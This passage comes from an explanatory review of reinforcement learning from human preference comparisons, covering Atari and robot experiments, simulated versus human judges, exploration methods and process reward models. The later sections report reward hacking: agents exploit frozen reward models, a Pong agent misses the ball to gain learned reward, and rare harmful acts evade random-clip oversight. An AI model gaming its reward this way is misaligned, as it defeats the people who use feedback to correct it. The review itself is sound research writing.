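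The Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. With a simulated judge, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. They approached it more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout.

These experiments test how well people can convey a goal that is already written down. The contractors were told how to judge each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to use its height to break near-ties. A designer who can write such a rule could often program it as a reward.

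The method is more useful for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Nobody had a formula for scoring either behaviour, so the evidence consists of videos. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so it is unclear how well an outsider would have done.

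### Clip length and the choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, with a simulated judge giving the answers. On the robot tasks, using single steps instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more informative, but less informative per frame. People needed some time to understand any scene, and beyond that their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips in that proportional range.

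They also trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though they contain less information. The totals varied so widely that the network had difficulty predicting them. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Which pairs to ask people about is less settled. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, together called an *ensemble*, on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and asked about those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than asking about random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from choosing pairs this way in Atari games. They used a single reward model and random pairs, and the model still fitted the answers well.

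Choosing uncertain pairs did help in Lee, Smith and colleagues' *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods that learn from comparisons. On a simulated four-legged robot, agents did better when judges compared pairs the reward model was uncertain about, although more of these pairs ended in ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible worked no better than choosing at random. The judges were simulated here too. People may also find it hard to judge the pairs on which the models disagree, in which case their answers would be least reliable on the most informative pairs.

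### People against simulated judges

Most research on comparisons uses simulated judges because they are free and answer at once, but the results apply only partly to people. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better. They were told to prioritize standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

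In most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels, or slightly worse. A set of human labels was often worth about as much as a simulated set 40% smaller. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, which may be because clips of under two seconds were too confusing to judge. The contractors who labelled the clips also made mistakes and disagreed with one another. They worked at irregular hours, so many labels came from the same short phase of training.

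Each of these results from human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the results from simulated feedback average three or five. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs of the same setup, so the success on Ant and the failure in Q\*bert could each be partly luck, although both have plausible explanations.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Atari games with agents that had also learned from human demonstrations. Human feedback worked better than the simulated judge's only in BeamRider. It worked about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Again, there was only one run with human feedback for each combination of game and number of labels.

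The researchers could trace some of these failures to what people had rewarded. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, but the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes earned more of the learned reward by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

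Simple labelling mistakes mattered less. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the simulated judge's answers, performance barely fell in most games but fell a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

The comparison also favours the simulated judge because its answers come from the game's score, which the researchers also use to measure success. A person who dislikes seeing the character die could communicate this perfectly and still train an agent that scores lower. The gap between people and simulated judges therefore reflects both human error and differences in what people want, and researchers can't separate the two using the final score.

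### Programs that imitate human error

One response is to make the simulated judge less perfect. Lee and colleagues built six judges for *B-Pref* and gave five of them one human weakness or habit each.

| Simulated judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Noisy | Picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs most when the clips are close |
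| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the case |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the clips are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the end of the clip counts most |

The short-sighted judge gives an event 20 steps before the end of a clip about 12% as much weight as one at the end.

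The researchers tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods generally did well with the perfect judge and with the judges that skipped or declared ties, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, the judges that skipped or declared ties were more useful than the perfect judge. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips may teach the model a difference that hardly matters, which is a good reason to let people answer "tie".

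How much label noise matters depends on what else the agent has to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues found that noise had only a mild effect in most Atari games, but their agents could also learn from demonstrations, and their reward model already allowed for 10% random answers. These differences may explain why the effect was milder than the harm from 10% reversed answers.

*B-Pref* uses simulated judges rather than real people, so it shows which errors would do damage but not which errors people make. Each judge also has only one weakness, while a tired person's judgments might be both noisy and short-sighted.

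### Fifty people for every pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) more carefully compared people with a perfect simulated judge. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The agents trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback in the first 190,000.

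The table shows the agents' returns as a share of what training on the true reward achieved at the same stage, averaged over ten runs. The early results follow a single round of feedback, in which people and the simulated judge labelled the same clips. The late results cover all the training after the last round.

| Task | Early, people | Early, simulated | Late, people | Late, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
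| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People were the better teachers at the start, when the robot mostly flailed. Over the whole feedback period, the two kinds of teacher did about equally well. After the last round, the agents trained by people fell behind, most of all at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people found it harder to guide the robot once its behaviour was close to the goal. In their example of learned walking, the robot is actually running, since both its feet leave the ground.

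Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the late gap. If each of 50 people made independent mistakes on 10% of the pairs, the majority would almost never be wrong. More likely, people couldn't see the remaining differences, or their idea of standing well differed from the formula's definition. Using only the pairs on which people agreed strongly did not noticeably improve the agents.

Researchers can thus reasonably use a simulated judge in place of a human to compare methods early in training, but it poorly predicts how well the finished agent will perform, which is what papers usually report.

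### Large sets of human labels

Many recent studies train agents *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, so that several methods can share the same human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated labels over seven sets of recordings. The difference comes entirely from two sets showing a two-legged walker. On one of them, the score was 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with simulated labels. On the other five sets, the average was 75.6 with human labels and 75.2 with simulated labels.

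Metcalf and colleagues' robot was also a two-legged walker, but the method and the particular labels seem to matter more than any general human weakness at judging how a machine walks. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings with labels from a different group of people, and its reward model reached 108.4, higher than the score from training on the true reward.

The design of the reward model made a particularly large difference in these experiments. On six sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, with labels from 100 people, a model that rated each step separately led to an average score of 60.7. A model that also considered the preceding steps reached 77.4. People judge a movement as a whole, and a burst of speed that ends in a fall may look good when each step is rated separately.

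### When judges disagree

Unlike a single simulated judge, human labellers often disagree with each other. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts their disagreement at around 25%, citing earlier work. Some of this is error. Two people who each mislabel 10% of pairs at random will disagree on 18% of them. But people may also want different things, in which case a single reward model learns a compromise.

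*PrefMoE* tries to avoid this compromise by combining four smaller reward models. Another network sets the weight of each model according to the clip. This raised the average on the walking and running recordings from 77.4 to 84.3. The combined model can apply different standards to different kinds of movement, but the weights do not depend on who gave the label. If two people choose differently between the same two clips, the model still learns only one reward for both of them.

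The extra capacity of four models might account for some of the gain. But the advantage almost disappeared when the same number of labels came from only ten people, which suggests that diversity also contributes. The combined model was also less affected by errors. When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the labels, it kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for the single model.

Serving people with different tastes requires knowing who gave each answer. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups with similar preferences and train one policy for each group. With only 50 or 100 good-or-bad labels per user, this generally satisfied users better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. However, all 30 users were simulated, with errors modelled on those in *B-Pref*. Each weighed the same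 three qualities, including stability and energy use, while real people may care about qualities that no one has listed.

Another approach is to ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Nayak and colleagues had people compare 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road vehicle and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, and the agent received the model's output, the human reward, in addition to an ordinary task reward. The table shows the results with the larger of two weights on the human reward. The last column is based on comparisons by three people who didn't know which policy had produced each route.

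| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty on large and uneven rewards | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Choices alone did not improve on the task reward, with which an agent succeeded about 67.5% of the time. Reasons made the routes much more acceptable to the judges, but the penalty did even better and required no human effort. Using both, with the smaller weight, gave the highest success rate, 78.3%. The differences are small for an experiment of this size, but they suggest that some errors that seem to come from missing human information come instead from difficulty dividing reward among steps, which a better-constrained model can reduce without more human input.

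Unlike simulated judges, people also bring expectations to a clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the agent could do. Someone who trusts a robot's steering might prefer a clip of it heading for a narrow gap, while someone who expects a crash would prefer a detour. The Bradley-Terry formula counts only the reward inside the clip, so it would treat these two people as disagreeing about the goal. Simple interventions changed people's beliefs, so the instructions given to judges can affect the learned reward function.

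Studies with real people are few and small, at least for robots that work alongside them. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records for studies of this kind that had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the people, and only 20 qualified. Ten of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants, and only two looked at whether the feedback was correct. Their crate-sorting experiment in virtual reality, described earlier, suggests that timing is another difference between people and simulated judges, which answer equally well whenever a program asks. No agent learned from the ratings in that experiment, so it is unclear how much timing matters for comparisons. But people who compare recorded clips always answer when the program asks, often long after the moment that might have alarmed them.

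## Does human feedback help agents find rare rewards?

Someone who compares clips can judge only what the agent has already done, so if the agent has never come near the reward, no clip shows how to reach it. A person can still help by noticing which failure came closer to success, as in the maze with 20 forks. This works only if people can see how the failures differ and the learning algorithm uses their answers well.

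### Passing cars in Enduro

In the racing game Enduro, the player earns points by overtaking other cars, which an agent that steers and accelerates at random hardly ever does. A3C, a learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, had difficulty with Enduro even when Christiano and colleagues trained it on the true score. Feedback from a simulated judge didn't help because it was based only on points, and agents trained on this feedback scored 0.

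Human raters did better, and the agent trained on their 5,500 answers beat A3C trained on the true score. They were instructed to favour clips in which the agent passed other cars and none passed it, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing, which in effect added the intermediate rewards that the game lacks. They were also asked to play the game for five minutes before rating, which probably helped them recognise progress.

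In Enduro, human feedback led A3C to a reward it could not find on its own, though the evidence is a single run. DQN, which estimates the value of each action and learns repeatedly from stored experience, reached about the same level from the true score without human feedback, so the feedback made up for a weakness of A3C. Ibarz and colleagues later combined DQN with a simulated judge and scored about 1,600 points with 6,800 labels and 1,400 with half as many.

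### Stuck in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues included Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero among their nine games because exploration in them is very hard. With up to 6,800 comparisons and no other guidance, their agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons did not improve their performance in Hero.

The simulated judge in these runs compared two clips at a time and mostly gave no useful feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to climb down ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach a key before it earns any points. When neither clip contains points, the judge usually declares a tie, so the reward model learns nothing about which way the character should go.

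A person might have noticed that one of the two characters was heading for the key. Ibarz and colleagues expected people to have this advantage, but they used human raters only with agents that had also learned from demonstrations. Even with demonstrations, human feedback produced worse results than the simulated judge's feedback in Montezuma's Revenge. The raters favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But instead of exploring further, the agents got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits".

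One likely mechanism resembles the loop in which an agent earns praise by stepping back and forth. The reward model scores about a quarter of a second of play at a time. Suppose raters like clips in which the character approaches a ladder, and the model learns to give 0.1 for every step near it. With a discount of 0.99, which these agents used, staying there for ever is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

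The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step it takes elsewhere, and an agent that has never reached the key has never received a reward that would make up for the loss. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by rewarding the agent only for getting closer. The raters intended something similar, but the reward model could not represent it.

The problem probably didn't arise in Enduro because an agent that drives fast enough to approach a car will usually pass it, and then there is another car ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the ladder is only the first step, and the next requires a different skill.

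### What demonstrations added

Ibarz and colleagues began training their agents with recordings of an expert game tester, who played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. It then kept them in its memory throughout training, and the algorithm penalised it whenever it failed to value the expert's action clearly above the alternatives. In some runs, a program also paired each clip from the first 500 questions with a clip of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without any extra human labelling.

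The third column of the table shows agents that learned from demonstrations, the automatic labels and a simulated judge. The last column shows agents that used the same algorithm but learned from demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
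| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

With the expert's five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge, about 20 minutes of play, the agent got past an obstacle that it had not passed with 6,800 simulated comparisons. Those comparisons would take a person about nine hours at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

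Comparisons still helped in most games, since agents that used them along with demonstrations did better than agents that only imitated the demonstrations. The exception was Private Eye, where comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program also used the demonstrations to produce labels.

Demonstrations have their own drawbacks. Warnell and colleagues' trainers could teach Bowling better than they played it, but demonstrating Montezuma's Revenge requires someone who can play it. The demonstrator's weaknesses can also carry over to the agent. In Enduro, the expert averaged only 641 points, and using demonstrations lowered the agents' scores from about 1,600 to 1,200. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips made the agents worse.

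Ibarz and colleagues tried to get around this by phasing out the pressure to imitate the expert. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents still needed the demonstrations. Imitation also failed when the black patch hiding the score was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the agent's view, and scores in the games that depended on demonstrations dropped to zero.

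In the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. They help when the agent can't reach the reward by itself, and in those cases even a few help a lot.

### Feedback that only chooses where to explore

A reward function defines success and guides the agent towards it. The raters in Montezuma's Revenge were trying to guide the agent, but the algorithm treated their answers as a definition of success. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) separate these two roles in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), uses people's answers to choose where the agent explores, but never trains the policy on them directly.

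The method applies to tasks whose goal is a particular state, such as a robot's position in a building or three blocks stacked in the right order. It repeats five steps:

1. The agent stores the states it has visited.
2. A person sees two of these states beside the goal and clicks on the one that is closer to it.
3. A network called the goal selector learns from the clicks to give each state a closeness score f.
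4. A program picks a visited state, the "breadcrumb", with a preference for high scores. The agent goes there using its current policy and then moves at random for a while.
5. The policy learns from the recording of this trip.

The goal selector learns through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score f of a single state in place of a clip's total reward. Torne and colleagues call f a distance in their text, but their training formula gives the nearer state the higher number. If f measures closeness throughout, the probability of choosing state s as the breadcrumb is

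p(s) = exp(αf(s)) / Σ exp(αf(s′))

where the sum runs over all visited states. The number α sets how far the program trusts the goal selector. With α = 1 and three visited states that score 3, 2 and 0, it picks them 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. With α = 0, it picks each equally often. Even a state that people wrongly rejected keeps some chance of selection.

The last step uses a technique called *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall. The recording of that trip still shows how to get to the hall, so the program relabels it with the hall as its goal, and does the same for every other state the robot passed through. The policy takes a state and a goal as input and learns to make the recorded action more likely for that pair. Every trip therefore yields many successful examples, even if the robot has never reached the kitchen.

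A mistaken click therefore does less harm than in ordinary preference learning. If people overrate the hall, the robot wastes time by setting out from there too often, but it gets no reward for staying. Torne and colleagues illustrate this with noisy feedback that produces a reward with several false peaks. An agent that maximises this reward can get stuck on one of them, whereas HuGE visits them all and still learns the way to the real goal. When the researchers added large amounts of noise to the labels, HuGE took longer to learn but still succeeded.

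The argument that the policy will eventually become optimal, even with bad feedback or none, is less reassuring in practice, because this could take a million attempts in the maze with 20 forks.

### A hundred labellers and one robot

Most of the evidence for HuGE comes from simulation. Torne and colleagues tested it on six tasks. Two were navigating rooms or a maze, and the others included stacking blocks and opening three parts of a kitchen in order. A simulated judge answered the questions using a hand-written measure of progress. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always explored from the best available state. It also did better than learning a reward function from the same kind of feedback, seeking out new states without guidance, and relabelling alone, which failed on the more complex tasks.

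The measure of progress behind these answers is detailed. In the kitchen task, it specifies which door to open first and how far the arm is from it. The experiments therefore show how well HuGE uses good directions, but not how well people give them.

For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected 2,678 labels from 109 people in 13 countries, recruited through acquaintances. The instructions gave the order of the three steps and included a video of a successful attempt. People took under two minutes on average to give 30 labels, so the whole set took less than three hours of work. The agent learned better from these labels than from the simulated ones, perhaps because people could see progress that the hand-written measure missed.

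It also learned better from the crowd than from four people who gave 1,670 labels. Torne and colleagues infer that more varied labellers do no harm. That seems right, but the crowd gave 60% more labels, so the comparison can't show that variety helped.

On a real robot, HuGE learned to pick up socks and put them in the right place with about 130 labels from one person. Training took 20 hours according to the main text and about 30 according to the appendix. A second task, drawing the letter U, took 150 labels and six hours. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent relied on human demonstrations. Before each task, the researchers trained the policy and the goal selector on five imperfect demonstrations because starting from scratch would have taken too long. There was no robot run with demonstrations alone, so it is hard to tell how much the labels added. In simulation, where the researchers did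 make this comparison, HuGE with demonstrations clearly beat imitation alone.

The drawing task also showed a limit of random exploration. Any wrong stroke stays on the board and spoils the rest of the attempt, so the researchers allowed only a few random moves at a time. A script also had to wipe the board between attempts. The method depends on the agent being able to keep starting over, which it often can't do outside a laboratory.

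People can spend more time labelling so that a robot spends less time practising, or the reverse. In a simulated building with four rooms, an agent that asked for labels more often needed fewer steps but more labels in total. Asking more often may be worthwhile for a slow robot, but in simulation, where practice is fast, labels are the scarcer resource.

### Agents that look for something to ask about

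HuGE uses human answers to direct exploration. The reverse also makes sense: an agent can explore on its own so that people have something worth judging. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, start training without any feedback at all. The agent first earns a reward for visiting states unlike those it has seen before:

r = log(distance to the k-th nearest visited state)

The reward is 2.3 if that state is 10 units away and 0 if it is 1 unit away. A robot trained this way moves in many different ways before anyone sees a clip, instead of twitching at random, so the first questions show behaviours that people can tell apart.

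PEBBLE also makes fuller use of each answer. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all of the agent's past experience with it, and the agent learns from that experience again. According to Lee, Smith and Abbeel, these two changes let agents learn harder walking and robot-arm tasks than they could with earlier preference methods.

Once questions begin, PEBBLE has no special reason to keep exploring. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, supply one with a method called RUNE. They train three reward models on the same answers and pay the agent a bonus wherever the models disagree:

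reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose the models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for one action, and all predict 0.52 for another. The first action's predictions have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With β = 0.1, its reward is 0.529, so the agent prefers it to the second action despite its lower average. This moves the agent towards behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given people's answers so far, and later questions can cover that behaviour. β shrinks over time, so the agent increasingly follows the learned reward.

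Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark. The table gives final success rates, averaged over five runs with a simulated judge.

| Task | Full labels, no bonus | Half the labels, no bonus | Half the labels, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer (10,000 labels) | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole (10,000) | 80% | 80% | 90% |
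| Unlock a door (5,000) | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door (4,000) | 100% | 90% | 100% |

On all four tasks, agents trained with the bonus and half the labels did at least as well as agents trained with all the labels and no bonus. If each answer takes four seconds, halving the labels would save a person between two and six hours per task. However, the results are too noisy to rely much on the exact figures. The 80% result for unlocking a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so the whole gain on that task could depend on one run.

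### Planning towards uncertainty

More recent methods carry the idea further. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give the agent a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from each action. Before it acts, the agent tries out many sequences of actions in this simulator and scores each one:

score = Σ γᵗ(r + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ(q + λ_qσ_q)

In this formula, r is the predicted reward at each of the H planned steps, and q is the predicted value of everything afterwards. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics (what will happen next) and the later value. The λs weight these terms, and the program adjusts them during training. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once it has used up its labels, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

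UBP2 also chooses its questions differently, favoring pairs of clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain, to avoid asking people to compare two kinds of failure.

Across ten Meta-World tasks, the success rate averaged over all of training was 76.1% for UBP2 and 60.8% for RUNE. A version of UBP2 that planned without seeking uncertainty reached 62.6%, so planning alone explains little of the advantage over RUNE. Most of it comes from what the agent explores and asks about. UBP2's lead was largest on tasks such as opening a drawer (77.7% against 35.9% for RUNE) and using a hammer (29.9% against 4.6%). Because these figures are averages over training, they are higher for methods that learn early and don't show which method performs best by the end.

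In tests that removed one part at a time, UBP2 unexpectedly still averaged 75.5% without its bonus for uncertainty about reward, the idea it shares with RUNE. Removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the average to 69.8%, and going back to a standard way of choosing questions lowered it to 69.3%. Exploring where the dynamics were uncertain was therefore the most useful kind of exploration in these experiments, and it requires no human feedback.

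These methods have mostly been tested on easier problems than Montezuma's Revenge. Meta-World's hand-written rewards give partial credit, for example for moving the gripper towards a handle, and the simulated judges use these rewards to compare clips, so they can rank almost any two failures. The experiments show that good exploration makes each label more useful when a judge can recognise progress, but they don't cover tasks where all the failures look the same.

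### Ten questions about old recordings

If the agent doesn't have to discover anything, it can manage with very few labels. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, start from a fixed set of recordings and ask only ten questions per task. They train several reward models and estimate how valuable each recording would be under each model. If V₁ and V₂ are two such estimates, the program looks for the pair of recordings, a and b, with the largest value of

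|(V₁(a) − V₂(a)) − (V₁(b) − V₂(b))|

Suppose one estimate gives the two recordings values of 8 and 2, while the other gives 3 and 7. The result is (8 − 3) − (2 − 7) = 10, and the person's answer will show which estimate is closer to the truth. If the second estimate is instead 5 points lower than the first for both recordings, the result is 0, since the estimates already agree on which recording is better.

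OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, and the next best method averaged 57.0. On a sweeping task, the full method scored 78.5, a version that chose questions at random scored 28.7, and a version that chose questions on which the reward models disagreed scored 18.2. Uncertainty about reward is a poor guide to choosing questions when it concerns behaviour that a good policy would never show.

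However, the recordings already contained useful behaviour, since about 5% came from a deliberately disturbed version of a program written to perform the task. Ten answers were enough to pick out that behaviour and build on it, but they could not have produced it. The name "in-dataset exploration" is slightly misleading because the agent visits no new states.

### Labels on reasoning steps

A long mathematical problem is like the maze for a language model. One wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, and a reward based only on that answer doesn't show which step was wrong.

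A person can provide that information by labeling each step, which is called *process supervision*. A model trained to predict the labels is a *process reward model*. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral in a large language model's solutions to competition-style problems. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

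*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes how the researchers avoided wasting labellers' time on solutions with obvious mistakes. Only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the current process reward model ranked several attempts at each problem, and people labelled the most convincing wrong ones. The researchers retrained the model several times along the way, so that the selected solutions kept containing mistakes the latest model would miss. Even this large human effort depended on a program to identify which final answers were wrong.

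Step labels can help with reasoning as they do in the maze, because the model can keep the correct beginning of a failed solution and look for a better next step. As with other feedback, though, if the model never writes the step that a proof needs, nobody can mark it as correct.

### Why automatic checks took over

Judges trained on human step labels were more reliable than those trained only on final answers, but the labels were expensive, and few people can judge a step in advanced mathematics. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to test their data-collection choices at large scale. *MM-PRM* (2025), which extends step-by-step judging to problems with images, describes expert labelling as high-quality but slow, costly and hard to scale.

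One replacement for human step labels scores each step by having the model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often the final answer is right. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, then step 4 is probably a mistake. This produces large numbers of step labels with no human input beyond the known answers. But the sparse-reward problem returns in its hardest form when no continuation ever succeeds, because every step then scores zero, including the good ones.

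Another approach, usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, uses no step labels and rewards only a final answer that a program can check. It is appealing partly because it costs less. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a program that compares an answer with the known solution is harder to game than a learned judge of steps, and that the program's decisions are easier to inspect. The paper also acknowledges that rewards given only at the end carry too little information, and proposes checking intermediate steps by program as well.

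In mathematics, such checks can now cover the reasoning itself. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge of proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from the proof checker Lean instead of people. Lean can reject a faulty step before the proof ends, so it can provide feedback as dense as human step labels. Unlike a count of successful continuations, it can also identify the kind of mistake in a step.

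Human step labels are no longer central to research on mathematical reasoning. Most of the newer methods that *LeanPRM* and *MM-PRM* describe get their labels from final answers, sampled continuations or formal checkers, and PRM800K serves mainly as the early human-labelled example. These papers don't show how much human labelling AI companies still pay for.

The change has also gone less far outside mathematics. When a language model works as an agent, such as by searching the web or using software, it is often unclear whether a single action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that process reward models for such work have to estimate this from the task's final outcome. Many other requests, such as one for a kinder letter, have no answer that a program can check, so human comparisons remain the obvious source of reward.

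Exploration also matters for chatbots trained on live comparisons. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such a chatbot learns mostly from the kinds of answer it already tends to give. The paper's method adds a bonus for answers unlike those that earlier comparisons covered, much as RUNE does for robot arms, and it outperformed other online methods on several benchmarks. With this bonus, judges can see more varied answers, but they still have to recognise a good one.

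## Does a learned reward correct a badly specified objective?

The case for learning a reward from people is that they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. Anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat circle its lagoon can see that it isn't racing, but writing a score that rules out every such trick is hard. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train an agent to keep level with the traffic instead of overtaking it. After about 1,300 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves, the agent stayed almost exactly alongside other cars for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this.

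People can also penalize faults that nobody foresaw. If an agent exploits a loophole and a person rates that behavior poorly, the retrained reward model gives it less reward. A hand-written reward stays wrong until a designer notices the problem and writes a better formula.

However, the agent maximises a network's prediction of people's answers rather than what they want, and that prediction can be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. A learned reward can therefore have its own loopholes, and correcting them depends largely on whether people are still judging the agent's behaviour when it finds them.

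### When the feedback stops

In one test, Christiano and colleagues had a simulated judge give all its feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game's objective from the early clips, and the agent became very good at that part.

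Ibarz and colleagues ran a stricter test. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The paper shows one run for each of these three games, and in all three the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

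The frozen models had worked well for the agents they were trained with, whose behaviour had determined which clips the judge saw. A new agent can reach situations the first never met, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to seek out situations where the model overestimates the reward. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing, because the learned rewards matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A reward could therefore come slightly too early or too late, and the agent may learn to hover where the reward begins, as in the ladder example.

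Continuing feedback helps because the judge sees clips of the agent's current behavior. If a trick takes up 20% of the agent's time, 36% of randomly chosen pairs include at least one clip of it, and the judge can soon mark it down. A trick that takes up 0.1% of the time appears in only 0.2% of pairs. Random clips are therefore a good way to catch frequent bad behavior but are likely to miss a rare act, even one that does great harm.

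The correction also takes time. Ibarz and colleagues requested fewer labels as training went on, and by the end they scheduled only about five comparisons per 100,000 steps (nearly two hours of play). When people gave the labels, new ones arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. Even with continuing feedback, scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But reward hacking persisted only when the researchers froze the reward model.

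A learned reward can correct a badly specified objective only if the rater sees the fault. More labels from a rater who approves of the fault will reinforce it. For example, a 1.7-second clip from an endless Pong rally shows a player competently returning the ball. A simulated judge that counts points would still prefer a clip with a winning shot, but the human raters valued hits over points and left the agent with a loophole, even though they kept giving feedback.

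### How far can training go before it backfires?

New human labels are expensive, so developers often train a language model on a reward model fitted in advance. The answers improve at first, but with enough training they get worse even though their predicted reward keeps rising. This is called *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when it happens.

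They needed a measure of how far training had moved the model, and used the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training, then

KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers

If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. When they trained models by reinforcement learning, the true reward gained followed

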